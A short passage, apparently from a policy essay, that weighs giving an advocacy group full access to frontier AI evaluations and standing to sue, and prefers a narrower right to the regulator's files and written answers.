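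The case for giving an advocacy group full access and the power to sue is theoretical, and AI would be a difficult place to try it. The group would need people who can understand a frontier model's test results, and METR and the government institutes are already competing for them. Each additional group with full access also makes a leak of dangerous details more likely, and advocates who sue over every close decision could delay useful models. A more modest version would give a group access to the regulator's files and a right to written answers, but not the power to sue. That would have been useful with CAISI, where outsiders have had to go to court to ask for the government's testing framework.
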